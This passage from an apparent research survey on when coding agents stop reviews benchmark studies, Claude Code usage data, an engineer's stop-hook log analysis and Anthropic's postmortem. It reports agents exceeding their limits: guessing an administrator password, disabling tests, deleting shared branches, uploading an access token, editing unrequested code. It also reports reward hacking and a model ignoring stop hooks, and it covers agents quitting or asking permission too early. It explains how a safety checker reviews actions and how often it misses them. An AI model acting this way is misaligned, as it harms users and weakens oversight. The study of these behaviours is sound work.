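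A comparison on one easy task gives cleaner evidence of wasted work. Every version trained on examples of up to 16K solved it in all eight attempts. The version trained on all the examples in one stage averaged 17.5 steps, while one trained on a selected half in a second stage averaged 9.9.

**Why longer examples stop helping.** An example that ends at 4K tokens usually leaves out the later part of a job, when the agent has to deal with its own mistakes. A longer example includes it. But late situations are also more varied than early ones. Most runs begin by looking at the files, whereas by step 30 an agent could be repairing any of hundreds of earlier mistakes, and few of these appear often enough in 59,000 runs to learn from. Dang and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit on how much worse the trained model imitates the full runs than the best possible model would:

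excess error ≤ *B*(*H*) + *k* × √((*C*(*H*) + log(2/δ)) / *N*)

Here *H* is the number of decisions that the examples retain, *B*(*H*) is the error from omitting later ones, *C*(*H*) measures the variety of what the model has to learn, *N* is the number of examples, *k* is a constant, and δ is the small probability that the limit fails. As *H* increases, *B* falls and *C* rises, so the total can be lowest at an intermediate *H*. If the variety quadruples, the second term roughly doubles, and the developer would need four times as many examples to offset the increase.

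The formula concerns how well the model imitates, not how many tasks it solves, and Dang and colleagues say it does not explain over-persistence. The cutoff may also affect stopping in a simpler way. When a run is longer than the cutoff, the model never sees the stronger model finish, so the 4K version learned how to end a task only from short runs. This follows from the design, but the experiment did not isolate the effect.

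Long examples were more useful in a second stage of training. Dang and colleagues first trained the model on everything up to 8K, then trained it further on the long runs whose later parts it already found most predictable. The best version reached 126 successes at 16K. In their control experiments, a second stage with all the long runs reached 123 successes, and one with a random three-quarters reached 122. Most of the gain over 110 therefore came from training in two stages, which also gave the model more practice on the long runs. Dang and colleagues conclude that selecting the right runs matters more than using all of them, but their controls suggest that selection played a smaller role.

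### Work after the first correct patch

A developer who wants to know whether an agent persisted for too long needs to know when it could have stopped. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, recorded the agent's patch, meaning its changes to the code, after every step. After the run had ended, they tested each distinct patch with the benchmark's hidden tests. If *F* is the first step at which the patch passes and *S* is the step at which the agent stops, then

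termination lag = *S* − *F*

Dividing the lag by *S* gives the share of the run that came after the first correct patch. The core experiments used two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 similar tasks in nine programming languages. The step figures are medians over solved runs.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
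|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First correct patch (step) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| End of run (step) | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
| Termination lag (steps) | 16 | 18 | 57 | 56 |
| Share of run after first correct patch | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Runs whose first patch was already correct* | 82% | 66% | 70% | 48% |
| Runs that broke a correct patch for good* | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

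\* Among runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also continued after solving the task. Haiku 5.5 took 54% of its steps after the first correct patch, the same share as Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual tasks, but its lag was only 10 steps, compared with 56 for Laguna-XS.2.

In 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one. For Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual tasks, stopping every run at its first correct patch would have raised the success rate from 48% to about 52%. In another 31% of the runs that reached a correct patch in that setting, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, so part of the measured lag there is repair work that stopping earlier would have avoided.

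Termination lag is measured in hindsight. An agent cannot see the grading tests, so it has good reason to check its work, as Cim and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, an agent's first patch is often more likely to be wrong than right. If Qwen3-Coder had always stopped after its first patch on SWE-bench Verified, its success rate would have been about 36% instead of 43.8%, because the first patch was correct in only 82% of the runs that reached a correct one. For Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual tasks, the same rule would have cut the success rate from 48% to about 25%.

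After producing their first correct patch, the agents spent 48 to 63% of their remaining steps on verification, mostly running and writing tests, and another 15 to 29% looking through files. In five of the six settings that Cim and colleagues analysed this way, only 2 to 6% of these steps changed the program's source code again. A maximizer might look for improvements and find none, but it would probably edit more than this. The agents seem more like satisficers that cannot tell whether their work is good enough yet.

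### Stopping when the agent's own tests pass

An agent can gather its own evidence by running the tests already in the project. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined what eight open models did after these tests passed, using about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first pass. Commands after the first pass accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, compared with 66% in another harness, SWE-agent. The same model therefore continued for much longer in SWE-agent.

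In about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests failed. This supports the case for further checking, but the checking rarely changed anything. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B still submitted the patch it already had in 80 to 87% of these runs.

Yang and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if a simple rule had ended each run once the tests had passed twice on the same patch. The effect of such a rule on the success rate is

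Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × δ

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule ends, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have gone on to change its patch, and δ is the net benefit of such a change: the share of changes that turn a wrong patch into a correct one minus the share that do the reverse. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B later changed its patch in 40% of the runs that the rule would have ended, with a net benefit of 0.08 per change. Stopping would have cost 2.8 percentage points, which implies that the rule applied in almost nine runs out of ten. In mini-SWE-agent, the benefit per change was about the same, at 0.07, but the patch changed in only 10% of cases, and stopping cost 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes did more harm than good, so the rule would have raised the success rate by 0.9 points.

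In 386 new runs, the rule reduced the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent by 23%, and the success rate fell by 1.0 point. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a bigger one. An earlier analysis had passed this test, but it had missed some of the agents' changes to the code. The models ran with their thinking mode turned off where possible, so the results may not hold for commercial agents that reason at length.

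Changing when the agent stopped was harder through prompting. Yang and colleagues replaced an instruction to test unusual cases with one to submit once the relevant tests passed, and this saved only 8.4% of the cost. When they asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes in 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch it already had would have passed the hidden tests.

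Training worked better. Yang and colleagues cut the model's own runs off at the second pass and added a submission there. They mixed these with examples of the model continuing normally at earlier points, so that it would not simply learn to quit. Over six training runs, the new model cost 30% less on average and its success rate fell by 1.2 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2. When they instead put the submission at random earlier points, the model gave up on almost everything and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

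Around 200 stopping examples were enough to produce this change. A developer could presumably make a model less persistent with little effort, but would risk lowering the success rate it reports on benchmarks.

### Tasks that an agent cannot finish

The agents in the experiments above could in principle finish their tasks, but *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could not. The researchers added obstacles, such as making the source code read-only, to 102 bug-fixing tasks. For each obstacle, they defined the evidence that should convince an agent that it needs outside help, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

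When the obstacle required outside help, the agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% continued until the harness cut them off. The agents could have ended the run and reported that their work was unverified.

The researchers then added a tool for passing the problem to a person, along with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34% to 6.7%, and further tool calls fell from 39 to 17.5. The effect differed greatly between models. For Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73 percentage points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had never reached it even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 20% of the runs that required it. Since all eight models had the same tasks and harness, these differences must come largely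 from the models.

Some of the extra persistence was harmful. Without the tool, 18% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs on these tasks included at least one unsafe action, such as guessing an administrator password or disabling a test. Across all models, the share of runs in which the agent took such an action after it had enough evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7% when the tool was available. Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training that rewards completing tasks. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained in different ways.

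Making it easier to stop also made agents stop too early in some cases. In ten runs, the agent asked for help without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared if it had tried again. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%. The experiment introduced the tool and the instructions together, so it cannot show whether the agents needed the tool or only needed to be told that stopping was acceptable.

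For Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool, the harness checked for the relevant evidence and reminded the model to review what it could still do. The reminders raised requests for help from 16% to 43% of runs. A script removed the obstacle after each request so the agent could continue, and the success rate on blocked tasks therefore rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On ordinary tasks, the success rate barely changed, going from 50.3% to 49.0%.

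### When stopping or restarting pays

Yang and colleagues estimate that perfect foresight about when to stop would reduce Qwen3.6-27B's costs in mini-SWE-agent by 75%. Slightly more than half of the saving would come from ending successful runs as soon as the work is correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed. Several studies from 2026 therefore tested whether a monitor, a program that watches an agent's run, can predict failure early enough for the harness to stop the run and start again.

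A monitor can be accurate and still make results worse. Restarting changes the success rate by

(share of runs stopped) × (*q* − *s*)

where *q* is the chance that a new attempt succeeds with the budget that is left, and *s* is the chance that the stopped run would have succeeded if it had continued. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on *q*.

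An example reproduces both figures. Suppose half of an agent's runs would fail, and the monitor correctly identifies 90% of both failing and successful runs. Out of 100 runs, it stops 50, five of which would have succeeded. If new attempts always fail, the agent loses those five successes. If 80% of new attempts succeed, it gains 40 successes and loses five. Restarting increases the number of successes only if *q* is above 10%, the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded.

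When an agent fails a task, new attempts often fail too, because some tasks are beyond the agent. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of open model and harness, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. It tested whether a monitor could tell successful runs from failed ones after 20,000 tokens. By that point, most agents in the largest data set had run a test and about a third had edited code. The paper measured the probability that the monitor gives a successful run a higher score than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

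The best simple monitor in that data set scored 0.61 when runs from different tasks were mixed together, but 0.50 when only attempts at the same task were compared. It had learned a little about which tasks were hard and nothing about which attempts were going badly. Mixed-task scores can be very misleading. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at a task scored 0.97 on mixed tasks, although it could not distinguish one attempt at a task from another.

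Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recordings to simulate restarts. Under a limit of 75,000 tokens, an agent restarted after 20,000 has 55,000 left and has to explore the code again. In one of the four combinations, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while letting a monitor restart half of the runs solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Continuing solved at least as many tasks with no more tokens in 223 of 224 variations of the limit, the monitor's threshold and the agent. In the other, restarting raised the share of tasks solved by less than 0.01 percentage points and used more tokens.

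Early in a run, then, continuing was better than starting over, because the monitor could not tell whether the attempt was worse than average and a new attempt had less room to succeed. Signs of failure appeared later. In the largest data set, the score for attempts at the same task rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of runs were still going by then. These results come from open models and fairly simple monitors, and a better monitor might detect failure earlier.

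The result also depends on what a restart discards. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor and used it to restart Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. Restarting from nothing barely changed the success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%, but it rose to 71.8% when the new attempt could use the edits from the old one. Anthropic's fresh sessions with progress files similarly keep the work while clearing the context. Systems like these can stop an attempt and still persist with the task.

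Another approach is to start several attempts and continue only the best. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, had a language model compare unfinished attempts against criteria written for that task and stage, and the harness continued the most promising ones. With eight candidates, the final choice solved 67.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, compared with 58.6% for an attempt chosen at random. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 71.4% and 64.5%.

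These gains suggest that unfinished attempts at the same task contain some useful signal, at least for a judge that can read them side by side and draw on lessons from earlier tasks. The signal is weak. In a related training experiment, the judge's ranking of two attempts agreed with their final results only about 60 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also used about three times as many tokens as a single attempt for Nemotron 3 Ultra and about eight times as many for Qwen 3.6 27B. Yao and colleagues gained 7 percentage points on Qwen, but many buyers would not pay for that many extra tokens in routine work.

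## Records of real use: how long coding agents work and why they stop

The experiments gave agents benchmark tasks and, in most cases, nobody to consult. In ordinary use, a person can answer a question, interrupt the agent or change the request, so turns also end for reasons that benchmarks leave out. Two sets of Claude Code records cover ordinary use. Anthropic measured turns across its customers, and in spring 2026 two compiler engineers analysed their own logs and argued that the agent had started giving up on work it used to finish.

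### How long Claude Code works

In Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

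A turn at the 99.9th percentile therefore lasted about 60 times as long as the median turn. If Claude were equally likely to stop at every moment, the ratio would be about ten (ln(1000) ÷ ln(2)), and the 99.9th percentile would be seven and a half minutes. The actual ratio is much higher, presumably because users ask for everything from a one-line answer to a large refactoring.

Anthropic argues that better models alone cannot explain the rise, because it was smooth across model releases and a more capable model should have caused a jump. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. This is plausible, but the chart shows a seven-day average and users may have moved to each new model gradually, both of which would smooth out a jump. The stable median doesn't rule out a more persistent model either, because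 short jobs end when they are done and a model that gave up less often would mainly lengthen the long ones. Anthropic says it can measure only the net result of these influences.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns also doubled and the new users never asked for long jobs, the new 99.9th percentile would be the length that one turn in 500 used to exceed, so it would fall even if established users worked as before. Growth in users during the autumn probably held the figure down in the same way, in which case established users' longest turns grew more than the chart shows. Anthropic also suggests that people may have spent the holidays on hobby projects and returned to more tightly defined work in January. In that case the peak was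 partly seasonal, and the chart may overstate the underlying growth.

Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, reads the chart as showing a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic mentions only the decline. A rebound tied to a new model would weaken the argument from smoothness, but the study appeared on 18 February, too soon after the release to establish that one occurred.

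A Hacker News commenter on the study objected that Anthropic was cherry-picking by looking at the 99.9th percentile. The figure would mislead as a description of normal use. A typical session has about four turns, so if long turns were spread evenly, only about one session in 250 would contain a turn of that length. But the longest turns are the relevant ones for learning how long customers let an agent work, and even these lasted a small fraction of the 30 hours that Anthropic had advertised for Sonnet 4.5. The chart leaves out non-interactive use, in which a script starts Claude with no one at the keyboard, and some of the longest runs probably happen that way.

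Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, although it acknowledges that time horizons and turn lengths are not directly comparable. An agent working six or seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 45 minutes, which would leave no overhang. Figures from Anthropic's own staff support the claim better. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of these sessions.

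A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), followed in June. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and measures work per turn in actions rather than minutes. A prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

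The amount of work also varied with the user's knowledge of the subject. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. Most of the gap therefore comes from other differences between the sessions, such as the tasks that experts choose.

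Users differ in persistence too. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 19% of those with novices failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. When an agent stops after two failed attempts, the user may have ended the session.

### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt it

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons behind 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. The most common reasons were these:

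| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something technical it didn't know | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | The help so far was enough for them to go on alone | 7% |
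| To ask for login details or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To get permission for an action | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

The left-hand column evidently describes pauses, since finishing the task is not among the reasons it lists. Many of these pauses were unavoidable, such as when an agent needed a password it didn't have. Others were a matter of policy. For example, an agent could choose between two approaches itself, as OpenAI's persistence prompt for GPT-5 instructs, and tell the user afterwards.

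Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It considers this a safety property that complements permission systems and human oversight. So at least one developer that advertises long runs also trains its models to stop. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. The study does not show that Claude stops at the right moments, and Anthropic notes that some questions may be unnecessary.

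The right-hand column roughly shows how often users feel that an agent has gone on too long. The 17% combines three complaints, including hanging commands, which are not a sign of persistence. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so interruptions for these reasons ended roughly 1 to 1.5% of turns. Another 14% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude had continued past the point where they needed it, although the task may have been unfinished.

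Experienced users also approved Claude's actions automatically more often. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the increases in automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. More interruptions can also mean that the agent is making more mistakes, as two Anthropic customers argued that spring.

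The table cannot show whether Claude stopped too early. If Claude stopped mid-job to ask whether it should continue, the classifier would probably label the question as a request for approval or a choice of approaches. Anthropic counts such a message as oversight, but a customer who wanted the job finished might call it laziness.

### Stella Laurenzo's analysis

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she leads engineers who build open-source compilers for AI programs, and she had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse its own session logs. Her collaborator Ben Vanik published the analysis and the script that detected when Claude tried to stop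 as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

The analysis covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and more than 18,000 user prompts, mostly from 30 January to 1 April. Laurenzo and Vanik describe agents that had worked alone for 30 minutes or more and had helped them merge 191,000 lines of code in one weekend. They say that by March, sessions stalled every minute or two and needed a person.

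| | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The script was a stop hook. Each time Claude tried to end its turn, the script searched the final message for any of several dozen phrases. If it found one, it kept the turn from ending and sent Claude an instruction, such as "Sessions are unlimited. Continue working." If Claude then tried to stop again, the script let it. The script caught 173 messages in the 17 days after 8 March and, according to the analysis, none before that date.

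The analysis classed only 18 of the 173 catches as premature stopping, with phrases such as "good stopping point". In another 40, Claude asked permission to continue, and in four it blamed the length of the session. These three groups, which are early stopping in the narrow sense, total 62 catches, or about 36%. In the largest group, with 73 catches, Claude attributed a failure to something other than its own changes. In a further 14, it described a problem as a known limitation or left it for future work. The five groups add up to 149, not 173, and the daily counts add up to 176, so the analysis was published with errors.

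The script also matched words without checking whether Claude was wrong. Its list included "existing bug", so it would have blocked a message saying Claude had fixed an existing bug, and "getting long", which could describe a function. Vanik's instructions to Claude included the rule that all tests pass before its changes, so any failure must be its fault. This may usually have been true in his projects, but the script could not recognize an exception.

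The figure of zero before 8 March needs the most caution. Laurenzo and Vanik's use of Claude Code rose from 1,498 requests to the model in February to 119,341 in March. At March's rate of catches per request, February would have produced only two to four, so finding none would be weak evidence of a change. But 7 March was their busiest day, with 11,721 requests, and at the same rate it should have produced more than a dozen. Either Claude's behaviour changed overnight, or the script was not yet running. Vanik gives no installation date, and he says he added each phrase after a specific incident. If he installed the script around 8 March, the zero does not measure Claude's earlier behaviour. Running the same list over saved messages from February would settle the question, but the analysis does not describe such a search.

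The change in how Claude handled files is better evidence, because the engineers could calculate it from logs covering the whole period. But the baseline is small, since the percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The work also changed, from two parts of one compiler in February, with one to three sessions at a time, to ten projects in March. New projects may require less reading, and an agent that gets its information from a helper could edit files it had not opened itself. The text refers to a single user with one subscription, so most of the logs may come from one person. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as saying every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but she gave no figures for them.

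Claude both produced the behaviour under study and wrote the analysis. In a first-person note at the end, it asks for its ability to think to be restored. A language model can't observe how much computation it receives, as Claude acknowledges in the note, so the note adds no evidence.

### Anthropic's explanations

Laurenzo and Vanik blamed a reduction in thinking, the text a model generates for itself before it acts. They estimated the length of each block of thinking from a signature attached to it. In about 7,000 cases where they could see both, the signature and the block's length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code stopped showing the thinking text, which made the change harder to check.

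Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April. According to VibeCodeHQ, he said that hiding the thinking affected only the display, and he attributed the shorter thinking to two other changes. Opus 4.6 had arrived on 9 February with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model vary how long it thinks. In early March, Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. He said no when asked whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline.

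Later in April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In it, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes to its products and said the API was unaffected.

**Lower default effort.** After Opus 4.6 launched at high effort, some users complained that it thought so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests found that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much shorter waits, so Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort on 7 April, saying that users preferred to start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The next model, Opus 4.7, had an even higher default.

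Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code also cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it was doing so, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

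On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Simon Willison, the programmer who copied the "winter break" test to his blog in 2023, accepted this account. He wrote that the complaints had real causes in the harness, not the models (Willison, 2026). He had 11 idle sessions open at the time, the kind of use that triggered the second problem.

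### What the postmortem explains

The dates in the postmortem and in Laurenzo's logs overlap only partly.

| Finding in the logs | When | Change at Anthropic | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated thinking fell by about two thirds | By late February | Adaptive thinking, 9 February | Whether this lowered the quality of the work |
| Fewer files read per edit | From mid-February | Adaptive thinking, 9 February | How much came from a different mix of work |
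| Thinking text disappeared | 5–12 March | Change to the display, according to Cherny | Users could not check this themselves |
| Script caught 173 messages | 8–25 March | Lower default effort, 4 March | When the script started; whether effort mattered |
| Interruptions and self-corrections rose further | 24 March – 1 April | Reasoning bug, 26 March | How many sessions the bug affected |

The length limit came two weeks after Laurenzo filed her complaint, so it can't have caused the problems she reported. The reasoning bug began the day after the script last recorded blocking a message, so it didn't cause any of the 173 blocked messages. It may have contributed to the rise in interruptions at the end of March, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls.

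Of Anthropic's three causes, only the lower effort setting could still explain the script's results, and the evidence for it is mixed. A model that thinks less might well hand back its work sooner. But Laurenzo and Vanik's estimate of thinking length hardly changed when the default did, going from about 560 characters in the first days of March to 600 after 12 March. Laurenzo also told Cherny that no combination of effort settings had changed Claude's tendency to stop or take the easiest path, though she was reporting her experience and gave no measurements.

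The decline began before any of the three changes. Claude's reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later, well before Anthropic lowered the default. Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate because of its timing, and some direct evidence suggests it could fail. On Hacker News, Cherny (posting as bcherny) described five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said that Anthropic was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off in the meantime. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its causes, and Cherny's examples concern false statements, not early stopping.

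Users also disputed Anthropic's reasons for lowering the default. In its postmortem, Anthropic says it wanted to shorten waits and let customers get more use out of their allowances. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) had described the change as a way to save tokens, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who called latency "a convenient excuse". Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry. Flat-rate subscriptions give Anthropic a reason to limit heavy use, as they did for OpenAI when users made the same accusation in 2023. Laurenzo and Vanik estimate that their March usage would have cost about $42,000 at the list prices of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, while the subscription cost $400. List prices overstate what Anthropic paid, and an incentive to limit use doesn't prove that this was why it lowered the default.

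The reversal of 7 April is nevertheless a well-documented case of commercial selection. Anthropic says it restored the higher default because of customer feedback, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic had lowered the default after other users said high effort was too slow, so customers pushed the same setting in both directions within two months. Those who complained about the lower setting wanted better results and fewer shortcuts, which for Laurenzo's team included an agent that did not stop to ask. Laurenzo and Vanik wrote that users like them would pay significantly more for guaranteed deep thinking.

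Complaints about stopping continued after Anthropic announced its fixes. In *Tell HN: Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, a user described a hook that blocks Claude from ending its turn if it has changed source code without running the tests afterwards. The user wrote that the hook had worked perfectly until Opus 4.7, which routinely ignored it. Though this is one person's report, with no count of how often it happened, it illustrates a limit of stop hooks, which can send the model back to work but can't make it run the tests.

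## Complaints and incidents in which agents did more than asked

A year before Laurenzo's team objected to an agent that handed work back, other programmers had complained about one that did work they had not given it. Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, users of the code editor Cursor wrote that it changed far more than they had requested. Developers now call this overeager behaviour, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for or would have approved.

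Persistence can lead to overeager behaviour because an agent that keeps going after a setback has more chances to do something its user would have refused. But an agent can also overstep in the first minute of a small job, or work all day within its instructions.

### Complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The forum thread *3.7 Sonnet way too good, way too bad* opens with praise for the model's code. The user then complains that the model "often goes overboard" on simple tasks, joking that a request to update an input produced new types, a test route, mock data and a pizza. Another user was editing a button when the agent, without saying so, added a component to check whether an API was working. When the user noticed, the agent apologized and removed the component.

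*Claude 3.7 overzealous and overstepping its bounds?* describes three more cases. A user asked Claude only to delete unused styling code from a page that already looked right. Claude deleted it, then wrote replacements that broke the page. When the user asked it to check the day's tasks in a database, it began carrying them out. Another time, it built the project and created duplicate test files before the user could review its changes. In *Claude 3.7 too eager to code*, users who had asked only for information or ideas found that the agent had edited their code.

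Instructions helped some users. One always ended such questions by telling Claude not to write any code, and said Claude had never ignored this. Others had written standing rules that Claude did not follow. Other companies received similar complaints. In *Complaint*, a post on the support site of the software company JetBrains, a user said they had asked its agent Junie to read one file before they began, and Junie started implementing a list of next steps.

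The model was only partly responsible. Cursor had changed its own software at about the same time, and the question in one thread's title, *Who is the over-zealous actor*, was whether the fault lay with the model, Cursor or both. The user who reported the three cases later wrote that Claude seemed "far more tame" after a Cursor update. If that impression was right, the harness could restrain the same model.

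Some customers switched models, including a user in *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor* who returned to Claude 3.5 because Claude 3.7 could spend five minutes going in the wrong direction and adding unwanted code. Another user in the same thread said that 3.7 generally wrote better code. Buyers can evidently reject a model for doing too much, as they had rejected GPT-4 Turbo for doing too little, but a few forum threads don't show how many did.

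Anthropic also reported that the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to reward hack. The report comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card, a safety report released with a model, and Taucher (2025) copied the passage to a mathematicians' forum. Anthropic defines reward hacking as maximizing a reward in a way that satisfies the rules of a task but violates its purpose, such as writing code that outputs the expected answers to pass the tests. Reward hacking explains faked solutions better than it explains an extra component that no test required. Still, training on hidden tests could encourage both faked solutions and unrequested additions, since extra work sometimes meets a requirement that the request left out.

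### How Anthropic defines and blocks overeager actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In an honest mistake, it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own. The agent might also follow hostile instructions planted in something it reads, or the model might have a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

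Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. Agents have deleted branches of code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager behaviour, although the first also fits its description of an honest mistake.

Claude Code ordinarily asks the user before it runs commands or changes files, but users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worries that users stop reading them. In auto mode, a second model replaces the user and checks actions that could do real damage. This model treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission, though it could under OpenAI's persistence prompt for GPT-5.1.

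Anthropic tested the checker on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it let 17% through. With so few examples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

After a block, the run continues, and Claude receives the reason with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal. The harness returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. At an error rate of 0.4%, wrong refusals alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 checked actions, so even a well-behaved agent would eventually have to stop. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made auto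 mode the default for individual and team subscribers, citing users' wish not to be interrupted.

### How often agents overstep in tests

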